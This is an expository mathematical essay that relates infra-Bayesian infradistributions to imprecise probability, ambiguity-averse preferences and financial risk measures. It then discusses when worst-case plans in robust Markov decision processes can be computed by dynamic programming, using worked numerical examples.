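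The functional E is concave because it is a minimum of affine functions, and monotone because the minimal points have no negative weights. We can recover the set from E by collecting every pair (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ E(f) for all f. The corresponding formula for a credal set on finitely many outcomes, as in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025), collects every distribution p such that E_p[f] is at least the lower expectation of f for all f. The duality theorem therefore closely resembles the lower envelope theorem, with scaled measures and constants in place of plain distributions. Its proof uses the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard tool of convex analysis.

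### Crisp infradistributions are credal sets

We can turn a credal set κ into an infradistribution by treating each of its distributions as an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0, and then taking the upper completion. The completion does not lower the value of any function, so E(f) is still the lowest expected value of f over κ. In particular, E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, so the set is already normalised.

Walley's gambles can pay more than 1 or less than 0, but this makes no difference here. Suppose a continuous gamble X pays between l and u. Coherence forces its price to be

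$$L(X) = l + (u - l)\, E\!\left(\frac{X - l}{u - l}\right)$$

so the values of functions between 0 and 1 determine the price of every continuous gamble.

We can also tell from the functional whether an infradistribution is crisp. It is crisp exactly when E(cf + a) = cE(f) + a for every c ≥ 0 and every a that keep the function between 0 and 1. Credal sets clearly have this property. Conversely, if E has it, the formula above extends E to all continuous gambles. The extension obeys the bounds and scaling axioms, and concavity gives superadditivity:

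$$L(X + Y) = 2L\big(\tfrac12 X + \tfrac12 Y\big) \ge L(X) + L(Y)$$

All three of Walley's axioms hold, so the lower envelope theorem supplies a credal set.

### Why bonuses break the betting interpretation

The belief that made policy P optimal included a bonus of 50 in state 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value of a function f under this belief is the smaller of f(s₁) and f(s₂) + 0.5. A gamble that pays 0.5 in s₁ and nothing in s₂ therefore has a value of 0.5. If that were a buying price, the agent would pay up to 0.5 for a gamble that returns at most 0.5 and might return nothing. Doubling the payoff leaves the value at 0.5, which violates the scaling axiom. If we still treat the values as prices and apply Walley's natural extension, we must conclude that s₁ is certain, because no other distribution gives the gamble an expected payoff of 0.5.

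Infradistributions can differ from Walley's lower previsions even when only one outcome is possible. A function is then a single number t, and Walley's axioms allow only E(t) = t. E(t) = √t also satisfies every condition in the duality theorem, though it is not Lipschitz. An agent that used √t as its buying price would pay 0.5 for a guaranteed 0.25.

The test for crispness implies that an infradistribution gives coherent buying prices only if it is crisp. The values of a non-crisp infradistribution are evaluations of a whole plan rather than offers to buy, and the bonuses stand for gains that the function f leaves out. Walley's argument that incoherent prices are irrational therefore does not apply to these values, but an infra-Bayesian cannot use it to justify them either.

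### Continuous functions and countable additivity

Walley's theory applies to every bounded gamble on any set of outcomes, whereas an infradistribution assigns values only to continuous functions. Suppose an outcome is an infinite sequence of bits. A bet that the first three bits are 011 is continuous, because any two sequences with the same first three bits give the same payoff. A bet that a 1 occurs *somewhere* is not continuous, because the sequence of all zeros loses the bet but is the limit of winning sequences whose first 1 comes later and later. An infradistribution assigns a value to the bet that a 1 occurs within the first n bits, for any n, but its definition gives no value for the unlimited bet. This matters little for an agent that only ever observes finite histories.

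Restricting the functions also restricts the distributions. Walley requires probabilities to be only *finitely additive*, which means that the probability that one of finitely many exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive distribution over the whole numbers can give each number a probability of zero and the set of all of them a probability of 1. This is impossible if the distribution is *countably additive*, because the probabilities of the separate numbers must then add up to 1. Troffaes also defines credal sets with finitely additive distributions. On a compact metric space, however, every linear, monotone and normalised rule for valuing continuous functions comes from a countably additive distribution, by a theorem of Riesz, so infradistributions need no others. Outside infra-Bayesianism, *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*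 (2025) also uses countably additive distributions. The differences in functions and in distributions both disappear when there are finitely many outcomes.

The scale from 0 to 1 is partly for convenience. Kosoy and Appel later allowed all bounded continuous functions, and replaced compact spaces with a wider class that includes the whole numbers. Sa-measures with negative weights are then excluded, because f(B) can be arbitrarily large and no bonus can make up for moving probability away from B. The upper completion therefore only increases b. They kept the normalisation E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 but admitted that it was more arbitrary on the wider scale, where 1 is no longer the best possible value.

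### A belief with a decision rule built in

The prices for A and B do not determine which of the two bets Walley's agent should take if it is offered one for free. In De Cooman's price-based version of Bewley's unanimity rule, an agent strictly prefers one gamble to another if it would pay a positive price to exchange the second for the first. Swapping a bet on A for one on B has a lower prevision of −0.2, and the reverse swap has one of −0.4, so the agent would pay for neither swap and has no strict preference. De Cooman gives the ability to represent such indecision as one reason to use imprecise probabilities.

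An infra-Bayesian agent with the same credal set takes the bet on B, because Kosoy and Appel define the value of a function as its worst case, and 0.4 is more than 0.3. They also treat two sets as the same belief if their worst cases always agree. Someone who accepts their representation of belief could still choose by another rule, such as Hurwicz's, but would need to reconsider which sets count as equivalent, because the upper completion adds a-measures with higher values. These don't change the minimum but can raise the maximum without limit.

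### Peng's sublinear expectations

Peng, whose work Kosoy and Appel found after developing their own, formulated the worst case in terms of losses. A *sublinear expectation* Ê is monotone, leaves constants unchanged, scales with positive multiples, and satisfies Ê[X + Y] ≤ Ê[X] + Ê[Y]. If we define L(X) = −Ê[−X], the inequality reverses and L satisfies Walley's three axioms. On bounded quantities, a sublinear expectation is therefore a coherent upper prevision. Peng then used sublinear expectations to build a theory of random processes, including versions of the normal distribution and Brownian motion whose variance is known only to lie in some range.

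The closest match with infra-Bayesianism beyond the basic axioms is in how the two theories combine uncertain quantities. Appel and Kosoy define the direct product of infradistributions E₁ and E₂ by

$$(E_1 \times E_2)(f) = E_1\big(x \mapsto E_2(y \mapsto f(x, y))\big)$$

This formula evaluates f over y for each fixed x, then evaluates the result over x. Peng's definition of "Y is independent of X" has the same nested form. In both theories the order can matter. When a coin toss decides whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn, taking the coin as x and the ball as y gives 40, the value when nature sees the coin land. Swapping them gives 50. The formula also gives nature more freedom than Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of independence does. For two draws that each have the interval [0.4, 0.6], a $100 bet that the colours match is worth $40 under the nested formula and $48 under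 Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition.

### Credal sets as partial information

Computer scientists use *domain theory* to describe partial results, such as the first few digits of a number that a program is still calculating. A domain is an ordered set in which higher elements contain more information, and increasingly informative sequences have limits. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) orders the compact credal sets over a compact metric space in this way. Smaller sets are higher, and single distributions are at the top.

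Edalat and colleagues also allow imprecise events, which they represent by two disjoint open sets, one of outcomes that definitely belong to the event and one of outcomes that definitely do not. In their sensor example, readings between 0.8 and 0.85 are definitely critical, and readings below 0.7 or above 0.95 are definitely not. If readings are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of a critical reading lies between 0.05 and 0.25, even with a single distribution. Edalat and colleagues prove that the map from credal sets and events to such intervals is *Scott-continuous*, meaning that it preserves the order and its limits. More information about the distribution or the event can therefore narrow the interval but never widen it.

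Appel had used a similar order for infra-Bayesian beliefs in 2021, placing one belief above another if it gives every function at least as high a value. The two orders agree for crisp beliefs. If one credal set contains another, the smaller set's minimums are at least as high, and the formula that recovers a credal set from its lower expectations shows the converse.

Appel wanted to let programmers attach infra-Bayesian uncertainty to any Haskell data type, including the results of unfinished computations. Edalat and colleagues instead derive rules for inference with credal sets and prove that some of those rules are complete. *Just Previsions* (2026), which develops Walley's idea for domain theory, requires F(ah) = aF(h) for every nonnegative a. That condition gives the zero function a value of zero and rules out bonuses like the one for policy P. Appel's *inframeasures*, which are infradistributions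 without the normalisation, need not satisfy this condition, so they cover beliefs that neither 2026 paper does.

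## What do infradistributions beyond plain sets of probabilities represent?

An infradistribution assigns to a function f the lowest value of λE_p[f] + b among its a-measures. In a credal set, every scale λ is 1 and every constant b is 0. Economists and financial mathematicians had relaxed both restrictions before 2020, and their results help to interpret λ and b. Broadly, letting b vary makes an agent's aversion to ambiguity depend on the size of the stakes, and letting λ vary makes it depend on how much the agent is sure to receive.

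### Penalties on distributions

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised agents that value an act f at

$$V(f) = \min_p \big(E_p[u(f)] + c(p)\big)$$

The minimum runs over all distributions p, and c(p) is a penalty between zero and infinity that equals zero for at least one distribution. The function c is convex and *lower semicontinuous*, meaning the penalty never jumps upwards at the limit of a sequence of distributions. Economists call preferences of this form *variational preferences*.

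Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes c(p) as nature's cost of choosing p. The model reduces to maxmin expected utility if the cost is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it, and to ordinary expected utility if only one distribution has a finite cost.

Maccheroni and colleagues keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms but weaken certainty independence. In their version, for all acts f and g, all constant acts x and y, and any fixed α strictly between 0 and 1,

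$$\alpha f + (1-\alpha)x \succeq \alpha g + (1-\alpha)x \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha f + (1-\alpha)y \succeq \alpha g + (1-\alpha)y$$

So changing the constant act cannot reverse a preference, but changing α can.

The belief that made policy P optimal in the complete class example fits this axiom. Its bonus of 50 in state 2 amounts to a penalty c(p) = 50p(s₂). Mixing each policy evenly with zero put Q ahead of P. Replacing zero with any sure payoff k makes P worth 30 + k/2 and Q worth 50 + k/2, so Q stays ahead.

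The same argument applies to every belief constructed in Kosoy and Appel's complete class theorem. The lowest bonus is always zero, so the resulting functional is variational, with c(p) equal to the expected bonus under p. Every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy is therefore optimal for some agent with variational preferences, and a scale of 1 is always enough for the theorem.

### The entropy penalty

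The best-known penalty comes from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, economists who adapted methods from robust control. Their agent has a best-guess distribution q but does not fully trust it. It uses the penalty θR(p‖q), where R is the *relative entropy*,

$$R(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

R is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A higher θ means the agent trusts q more. Economists call the resulting preferences *multiplier preferences*.

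We can calculate the minimum exactly. Let Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)], and define a new distribution p* by p*(s) = q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ)/Z. This shifts probability towards states with low utility. If we substitute p* into the definition of relative entropy and rearrange, we get

$$E_p[u] + \theta R(p \,\|\, q) = \theta R(p \,\|\, p^*) - \theta \ln Z$$

Only the term θR(p‖p*) on the right depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = p*. The value of the act is therefore −θ ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

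With θ = 1, a bet that pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin has a value of −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2), or about 0.38, compared with an expected value of 0.5. Nature lowers the probability of winning to 0.27, which adds a penalty of 0.11. The table shows what happens when the prize changes and, for comparison, includes a maxmin agent that allows any probability of winning from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Prize | Expected value | Maxmin value | Value with the entropy penalty | Nature's choice of winning probability under the penalty |
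|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.049 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.00005 |

The maxmin agent always values the bet at 80% of its expected value. The agent with the entropy penalty is almost neutral about the small bet and extremely cautious about the large one. It never values such a bet above ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the prize, because that is the penalty for the distribution under which the agent is certain to lose. Hansen and Sargent also considered a version that takes the minimum over all p with R(p‖q) below a fixed limit. This is a maxmin rule with a credal set, so it values small and large bets at the same fraction of their expected value. Strzalecki notes that applied economists prefer the penalty because it is easier to work with.

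His main theorem shows that multiplier preferences are the variational preferences that obey Savage's sure-thing principle. They obey it because the agent ranks acts by E_q[−exp(−u/θ)], which is a sum over states, so any state where two acts give the same outcome does not affect the comparison. When the acts involve no lotteries, an observer cannot tell this agent from an expected-utility maximiser with prior q and a more sharply curved utility function.

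The agent can still make Ellsberg's choices with two urns. It treats a draw from the known urn as a lottery, so a bet with a prize of 1 is worth 0.5 there and only 0.38 on the unknown urn. With the three-colour urn, Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so a multiplier agent cannot make them if the states are the three colours. It can make them if the states are the possible compositions of the urn and the draw is a lottery, because the chance of drawing red is then the same in every state while the chance of drawing black varies. Maxmin expected utility produces Ellsberg's pattern under either description.

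### Capital requirements in finance

Financial mathematicians reached similar formulas by asking how much capital a bank should hold. A *risk measure* ρ(X) is the amount of cash that a regulator would want added to a position with uncertain payoff X. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, call a risk measure *coherent* if it has four properties:

- A position that never pays less than another needs no more capital.
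- Adding a sure amount a to a position lowers its requirement by a.
- Doubling a position doubles its requirement, and likewise for other positive multiples.
- Two positions held together need no more capital than the sum of their separate requirements.

With finitely many outcomes, ρ is coherent exactly when it equals the highest expected loss over some set of test distributions. Then −ρ(X) is the lowest expected payoff over the same set, so −ρ is a coherent lower prevision and a crisp infradistribution.

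*Conditional value at risk* is an example. At the 5% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The test distributions are those that multiply the reference probability of each outcome by at most 20. Suppose a loan loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. The worst distribution raises the probability of default to 0.8, so the requirement is 80. For two such loans with independent defaults, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 0.16% in which both default and 4.84% in which one does. The average loss is 103.2, well below the 160 obtained by adding the loans' separate requirements.

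*Value at risk*, an older measure, is the smallest amount that losses exceed with at most 5% probability. It is zero for one loan but 100 for the pair, because the probability of at least one default is 7.84%. Value at risk therefore violates the last property on the list and penalises a bank for diversifying.

The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown urn is also an instance of conditional value at risk. If the reference distribution is a fair draw and the level is 5/6, no colour can have a probability above ½ × 6/5 = 0.6.

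In 2002, Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied dropped the requirement that risk grow in proportion to the position. A bank may find a large holding disproportionately hard to sell, so doubling it can more than double the risk. They replaced the last two properties with convexity, which says that a mixture of two positions is no riskier than the corresponding average of their risks. Their *convex risk measures* have the form

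$$\rho(X) = \max_P \big(E_P[-X] - \alpha(P)\big)$$

where α(P) is a penalty. If we change the sign, this is the formula of Maccheroni and colleagues, with α in place of c. The entropy penalty gives the *entropic risk measure*, θ ln E_Q[exp(−X/θ)]. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe the links between risk measures and the theory of preferences under uncertainty as strong.

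### Confidence in a distribution

All the models so far have λ = 1. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, keep b at zero and vary λ. Their agent has a degree of confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1 in each distribution p, with full confidence in at least one. It ignores distributions with confidence below a threshold α₀ and values an act at

$$J(f) = \min_{p:\, \varphi(p) \ge \alpha_0} \frac{1}{\varphi(p)}\, E_p[u(f)]$$

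The worst possible consequence has utility zero, so each distribution p corresponds to an a-measure with b = 0 and λ = 1/φ(p), where λ ranges from 1 to at most 1/α₀.

For the unknown urn, Chateauneuf and Faro suggest φ(β) = 4β(1 − β), where β is the proportion of red balls. With α₀ = 0.75, β can range from 0.25 to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 on red has its lowest value at β = 0.25, where it is worth 0.25/0.75, or a third. A maxmin agent with the same range of β would value it at a quarter. The minimum can still fall on an implausible distribution, but the expected payoff is then scaled up, by 4/3 at β = 0.25.

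Adding a sure payoff of 1, so that the agent receives 2 on red and 1 on black, raises the bet's value from 0.33 to about 1.46. The increase is more than 1 because nature moves to a more plausible distribution, with β = 0.41, since at β = 0.25 it would have to scale up the sure payoff too. Chateauneuf and Faro call this extra gain an attraction for certainty, and one of their axioms limits it. In the example, a sure payoff of 1 can add at most 4/3.

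They also replace certainty independence with *worst independence*, under which mixing two equally good acts with the worst consequence leaves them equally good. If α₀ = 1, their model reduces to maxmin expected utility.

Kosoy and Appel suggested that a scale below 1 could reflect a chance that the agent never gets to draw from the distribution, but they did not know how to interpret a scale above 1. Chateauneuf and Faro's model offers one interpretation, in which a scale of 4/3 means a confidence of 0.75.

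An agent that becomes less cautious as its sure wealth grows has *decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, shows that the preferences with constant aversion are exactly the variational preferences. The urn example is a decreasing case, and any infradistribution with b = 0 behaves similarly because its scales are at least 1.

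### The classes of infradistribution

Kosoy and Appel divide infradistributions into classes without referring to these models. Their tests apply on the wider scale, where f can be any bounded continuous function. In them, c is any constant and a is any nonnegative number. The minimal points are the a-measures that determine the infradistribution's values. The last column is derived from the formulas above.

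| Class | Test | Minimal points | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | E(c + af) = c + aE(f) | λ = 1, b = 0 | Maxmin expected utility, coherent risk measures |
| C-additive | E(c + f) = c + E(f) | λ = 1 | Variational preferences, convex risk measures |
| Homogeneous | E(af) = aE(f) | b = 0, λ ≥ 1 | Confidence preferences, for payoffs of at least zero |
| Cohomogeneous | E(1 + af) = 1 − a + aE(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 | Confidence weights on shortfalls |
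| General | Monotone, concave, E(0) = 0, E(1) = 1 | λ + b ≥ 1 | Uncertainty-averse preferences, with an exception |

For the C-additive class, normalisation requires the lowest b to be zero, meaning that some distribution has no penalty. For the homogeneous class, E(1) = 1 requires every scale to be at least 1.

We can also recover both economic models from E. For a distribution p with λ = 1, the smallest b that keeps E_p[f] + b at or above E(f) for every f is the largest value of E(f) − E_p[f]. This is Maccheroni and colleagues' formula for their penalty. With b = 0 and nonnegative payoffs, the smallest possible λ is the largest value of E(f)/E_p[f]. Its reciprocal is Chateauneuf and Faro's formula for the highest confidence function that represents the agent's preferences.

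The cohomogeneous class looks obscure until we measure payoffs downwards from 1. When b = 1 − λ, an a-measure values f at

$$\lambda E_p[f] + 1 - \lambda = 1 - \lambda E_p[1 - f]$$

The agent multiplies each distribution's expected shortfall below 1 by a scale of at most 1, using smaller scales for distributions it doubts. The value of a bet is 1 minus the largest weighted shortfall. If the scale for the urn is 4β(1 − β), the worst case for a bet on red is β = 1/3, where the weighted shortfall is 16/27, so the bet is worth about 0.41. Kosoy and Appel interpret each of these a-measures as an experiment that goes ahead with probability λ and otherwise pays the agent 1.

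Any two of the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive conditions imply the third, since any two of b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1 do. An infradistribution that meets two of them is therefore crisp. Kosoy and Appel also single out *sharp* infradistributions, whose credal set contains every distribution over some compact set of outcomes. A sharp infradistribution gives f its lowest payoff in that set, with no probabilities involved.

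The closest economic model to the general case is in *Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, which covers a wider class than variational preferences. It requires independence among lotteries but has no axiom about mixing uncertain acts with constants. Most infradistributions produce rankings in this class, because concavity implies that the agent likes mixtures. The exceptions are infradistributions that do not always assign a higher value to a larger sure payoff. For example, suppose an infradistribution is built from two a-measures, one with λ = 2 and b = 0 and the other with λ = 0 and b = 1. A sure payoff t is then worth the smaller of 2t and 1. This construction meets every condition for an infradistribution, yet the agent is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and a sure 1.

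Different infradistributions can also give the same ranking. With one possible outcome, E(t) = t and E(t) = √t rank all payoffs the same way. The difference matters only when the agent averages E with other beliefs, for instance under a prior over hypotheses. The ranking does determine the infradistribution among those that are C-additive or homogeneous, with payoffs between 0 and 1. A sure payoff t has value t under both conditions, so the value of any payoff function f is the sure payoff that the agent considers equally good.

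### Where the match is imperfect

When utilities are bounded, choices do not determine the penalty. In the earlier fair-coin example with the entropy penalty and θ = 1, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Nature's best response always gives heads a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. The entropy formula gives a penalty of 0.69 to the distribution that makes tails certain, but any penalty from 0.38 upwards, including infinity, would lead to the same choices.

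Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, prove that there is always a lowest and a highest suitable penalty, and that every convex, lower semicontinuous function between them is also suitable. They use the lowest penalty to describe the agent's attitude to uncertainty and the highest to describe how much uncertainty the agent perceives. The highest fits this role because the closure of the set where it is finite is the smallest credal set that nature needs to search. In the example, that set is the interval from 0.27 to 0.73. The two penalties coincide if utilities are unbounded.

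Kosoy and Appel's upper completion always yields the lowest penalty, because it adds every a-measure that leaves the values unchanged. Keeping only the minimal points then removes the redundant a-measures. For example, "tails for certain" with b = 0.38 is not minimal, because it is the sum of a distribution with a 0.27 probability of heads and b = 0.11 and an sa-measure that moves 0.27 of probability from heads to tails and has b = 0.27.

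Confidence preferences depend on where zero lies on the utility scale. Chateauneuf and Faro point out that adding a constant to all utilities can change their agent's choices if α₀ is below 1. On Kosoy and Appel's original scale, zero is the worst possible payoff, as it is in the economic model. On their wider scale, payoffs can be negative, and when they are, nature prefers a large λ. In the urn example above, a sure loss of 1 would have a value of −4/3. Confidence preferences do not cover losses, so the economic axioms neither support nor forbid this valuation.

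Infinite sets of outcomes raise a further problem. Maccheroni and colleagues allow finitely additive probabilities and add a continuity axiom when they want countable additivity. Kosoy and Appel use continuous functions, and when the space of outcomes is not compact, they also require the infradistribution to depend almost entirely on f's values on a compact set. An entropy penalty around a normal distribution fails this requirement on their wider scale of payoffs. Suppose f is 0 between −K and K and −M elsewhere. If M is large, the value of f is close to −M plus a constant that depends on K, so it falls almost one for one with M, however wide the interval is. The penalty meets the requirement if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because the worst-case distribution then gives no event more than e^(1/θ) times its original probability.

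In the economic models, b measures how implausible a distribution is, whereas in infra-Bayesianism it usually records what the agent would have gained if it had observed something else. An agent with the belief that favours policy P need not think state 2 unlikely, even though it chooses exactly as if state 2 carried an implausibility penalty of 50.

### Results that infra-Bayesianism could borrow

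Kosoy and Appel note that Walley and Peng had already studied the crisp class, but name no earlier counterparts for the other classes. No infra-Bayesian text appears to cite variational preferences, confidence preferences or convex risk measures. By 2020, economists had been adding constants to distributions for at least fourteen years as a way to value plans before any observation, and the method was older in finance. Kosoy and Appel's claim to novelty therefore has to rest on what the constants do when the agent updates.

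The most obvious result to borrow from decision theory is an axiomatic foundation. Weak certainty independence would justify C-additive infradistributions in terms of preferences, and worst independence would do the same for homogeneous ones on nonnegative payoffs. But these theorems assume that the agent can rank all acts, including those that pay in lotteries whose outcomes cannot influence nature's choice. An infra-Bayesian agent that ranks only a finite list of deterministic policies reveals much less about its preferences, so the theorems do not settle Kosoy and Appel's conjecture about which rankings an infradistribution can reproduce.

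Economists also have a theory of when one agent is more averse to ambiguity than another. For variational preferences with the same utility function, the more averse agent has a smaller lowest suitable penalty for every distribution. Equivalently, that agent values no act more highly than the other agent does, which is Appel's ordering of infra-Bayesian beliefs restricted to the C-additive class. Strzalecki's axioms also link θ to observable choices, so an experimenter could estimate it from the prices a subject would pay for bets on the two urns.

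Other candidates concern decisions over time. *Dynamic variational preferences* (2006) extends the penalty model to sequences of choices. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* adds an axiom of dynamic consistency to the coherent case and shows that the measures satisfying it can be written as worst-case conditional expectations. Results like these could help identify the infradistributions for which an agent can plan one step at a time.

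## When can a worst-case plan be computed one step at a time?

An agent that makes ten yes-or-no choices, and sees one of two results after each, has 2¹⁰²³ plans. Planners avoid comparing them all by working backwards. They find the best last choice after every history of choices and results, use the resulting values to find the best second-to-last choice, and so on. This takes only about 350,000 comparisons. Richard Bellman named this method *dynamic programming* in the 1950s. It always finds the best plan for an agent with a single probability distribution, but it can fail for an agent with a credal set, because the worst distribution for one step may not be the worst for another.

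Suppose a machine runs twice and each success pays 1. It succeeds with probability p on the first run and 1 − p on the second, and the agent knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected total is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p, so the worst-case expected total is also 1. An agent that works backwards values the second run at 0.2 (the worst p is 0.8), then adds 0.2 for the first run (the worst p is 0.2), and gets 0.4. It would therefore accept a sure 0.9 in place of a gamble with an expected total of 1 for every possible p.

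The mistake comes from letting nature choose p twice. This doesn't change the result if the same p is worst for both steps. For example, if the machine succeeded with probability p on both runs, either calculation would give 0.4.

### The robust Bellman equation

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The agent wants a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

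In a *robust* MDP, the agent knows only that P belongs to some set 𝒫, and it wants the policy with the highest worst-case total. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the robust version of Bellman's equation, where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

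For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose an agent can run a working machine fast or slowly. Running it fast gives a reward of 2 per step and breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Running it slowly gives a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.05. A broken machine gives no further reward. If the agent always runs it fast, the worst-case value solves v = 2 + 0.9 × 0.7v, which gives about 5.4. Always running it slowly gives v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95v, or about 6.9, so the robust agent runs it slowly. An agent that assumed a breakage probability of 0.2 would value always running it fast at about 7.1 and choose that.

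The robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution when 𝒫 is compact. To see why, treat its right-hand side as an operation T that turns one list of values into another. Suppose two lists v and w differ by at most δ in any state.

1. For a fixed policy and a fixed P, the right-hand side averages the values and multiplies them by γ, so its results for v and w differ by at most γδ.
2. Taking a minimum over P, and then a maximum over policies, cannot increase that difference.
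3. Applying T therefore shrinks the largest difference between any two lists by at least a factor of γ.

An operation with this property is called a *contraction*. It has a single fixed point v\*, and repeated applications of T approach v\* from any starting list. This procedure is called *robust value iteration*. With γ = 0.9, it reduces the initial error by a factor of ten in 22 rounds.

The argument proves that a solution exists, but not that it equals the value of the agent's best plan. In the two-run example, the equation's only solution is 0.4, which is not the value of the best plan.

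### Does nature choose separately for each action?

The solution is correct if 𝒫 is compact and convex and nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. Formally, 𝒫 is *s-rectangular* if it consists of every combination of one element from each set 𝒫ₛ, where each state s has its own set. It is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature can also choose separately for each action within a state. The two-run example fails both conditions because its two runs are different states that share p.

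The two-colour urn shows how the conditions differ. It has one state, in which the agent can bet on red or black. If the same proportion of red balls, between 0.4 and 0.6, applies to both bets, the set is s-rectangular, and choosing a colour by a fair coin toss is worth 50, as it is when nature can't see how the coin lands. If nature can choose a different proportion for each bet, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and the toss is worth only 40, as it is when nature can see the result.

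With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature minimises each action's value separately, so the equation simplifies to

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

A mixture of actions is then worth the average of their separate values, which can't exceed the highest of them, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may need to randomise in order to hedge. Grand-Clément shows that it never needs to mix more than d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the dimension of nature's set there. In the urn example d = 1, so mixing two bets is enough. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even in simple problems. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the agent should choose the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

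J. K. Satia and Roy Lave introduced robust MDPs in 1973, using sets that are now called (s,a)-rectangular. The modern theory dates from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. They showed that optimal policies for (s,a)-rectangular sets can be deterministic and depend only on the current state, and they gave fast ways to calculate the inner minimum for several kinds of set, including sets of all distributions close to an estimate. Yann Le Tallec studied the s-rectangular case in 2007, and Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem gave it its present name in 2013.

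### Can the agent find out what nature chose?

Convexity matters as well as rectangularity. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, each of two actions leads either to a state that pays 1 or to a state that pays nothing, and the agent then returns to the start. Nature decides once, at the beginning, which action leads to the paying state. If the agent must follow the same rule on every visit, its best option is to toss a coin each time, which earns 2.37 with γ = 0.9. If it can instead toss the coin once, see where that action leads, and use the good action from then on, it earns 4.29.

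The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37. Nature's set is s-rectangular but has only two members. If we replace it with its convex hull, nature can make both actions succeed half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and 2.37 is the correct answer.

This does not contradict the earlier result that taking a convex hull never changes the worst case, because that result applies to distributions over whole histories. Averaging two of those distributions amounts to tossing a coin once, before the first step, to decide which action is good. Averaging the transition probabilities instead amounts to tossing a new coin on every visit, which gives nature new strategies.

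Nature might also be able to change its choice on every visit. This makes no difference to the agent's best guarantee if the set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, but it can make a large difference without rectangularity. Suppose there are two states and no decisions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One transition rule sends it to the first state from anywhere, the other sends it to the second state from anywhere, and nature can mix them. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns at least about 4.99 if nature must fix its mixture permanently, but nothing if nature can alternate between the rules, because the agent then moves at every step.

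### Why the general problem is hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that solving robust MDPs with arbitrary sets is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément presents a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. A traveller moves among n towns along one-way roads, earns 1 whenever they are in the first town, and makes no choices. Nature picks the probability of each road to delay the traveller's visits to the first town. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads into it, which limits the average time between visits to the first town to at most n steps. The traveller's expected discounted reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and nature can push it that low only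 if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a round trip is NP-hard.

The constraint on incoming roads breaks rectangularity because it ties together nature's choices in different towns. Without this constraint, nature faces an ordinary MDP of its own, with the same states and with transition probabilities as actions, which it can solve by working backwards.

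Some non-rectangular problems are still easy. If the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, the expected total is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that linear programming can then find the best policy for any set of rewards with flat sides, rectangular or not. The two-run example is one of these easy problems, since p affects the payoffs but not what happens next, and the 0.4 comes from applying the wrong method to it.

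### What rectangularity costs

If a set is not rectangular, we can make it so by adding every combination of its members' transition probabilities in different states. In the two-run example, this adds the case where each run succeeds with probability 0.2. The enlarged set contains the original one, so the robust Bellman equation still gives a lower bound on what the agent can guarantee. But the bound may be too low and the policy too cautious. Over a hundred such pairs of runs, the agent would assign a value of 40 to a gamble worth 100.

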